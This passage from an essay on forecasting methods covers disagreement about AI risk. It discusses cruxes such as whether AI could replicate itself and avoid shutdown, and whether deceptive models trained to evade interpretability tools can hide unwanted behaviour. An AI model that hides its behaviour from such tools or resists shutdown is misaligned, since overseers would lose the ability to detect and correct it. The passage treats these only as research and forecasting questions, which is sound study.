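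A crux can inform both sides without bringing their views closer together. One of the best cruxes for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could replicate itself autonomously and avoid shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The groups' other cruxes mostly differed. The concerned participants would learn most from results about alignment research, and the skeptics from the development of lethal technologies or demonstrations of AI seeking power.

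Splitting a dispute can still settle parts of it for good. In CaML's poll, 84% of the public voters agreed that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behavior from interpretability tools, which researchers use to examine a model's internal workings. CaML's panel was almost evenly divided, and some of its members said that the answer depended on how developers train the model. An organizer could replace that statement with narrower questions:

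- Can the tools detect deceptive behavior that researchers have deliberately trained into a test model?
- How much less do they detect after developers have trained the model to evade them?
- Will the same results hold for much more capable models?
- How many missed cases are acceptable?

Researchers can answer the first two questions by experiment, because the team that builds the test model knows what it has hidden. The organizer can collect forecasts before the experiment and then pay the forecasters according to a proper scoring rule. The question about acceptable risk depends partly on values, and better evidence will not make people agree on it.

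The remaining question, about more capable models, may resolve too late to guide a decision, so it is well suited to votes and vote predictions. By then the organizer would also have each expert's record on the experiments. The limit that Prelec and colleagues proved covers only votes and confidence on a single question, so it doesn't apply when this record is used too. The record is useful only if experts who are good at predicting today's models are also good at predicting later ones, and the tournament's results don't show that they are.

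The collaboration took eight weeks and dozens of hours from most participants, while a survey with vote predictions takes minutes. An organizer could begin with the survey and then ask the people who disagreed with their own camp, such as the ten in the panel of 40, what observation would change their minds. Their answers would be good candidates for cruxes.
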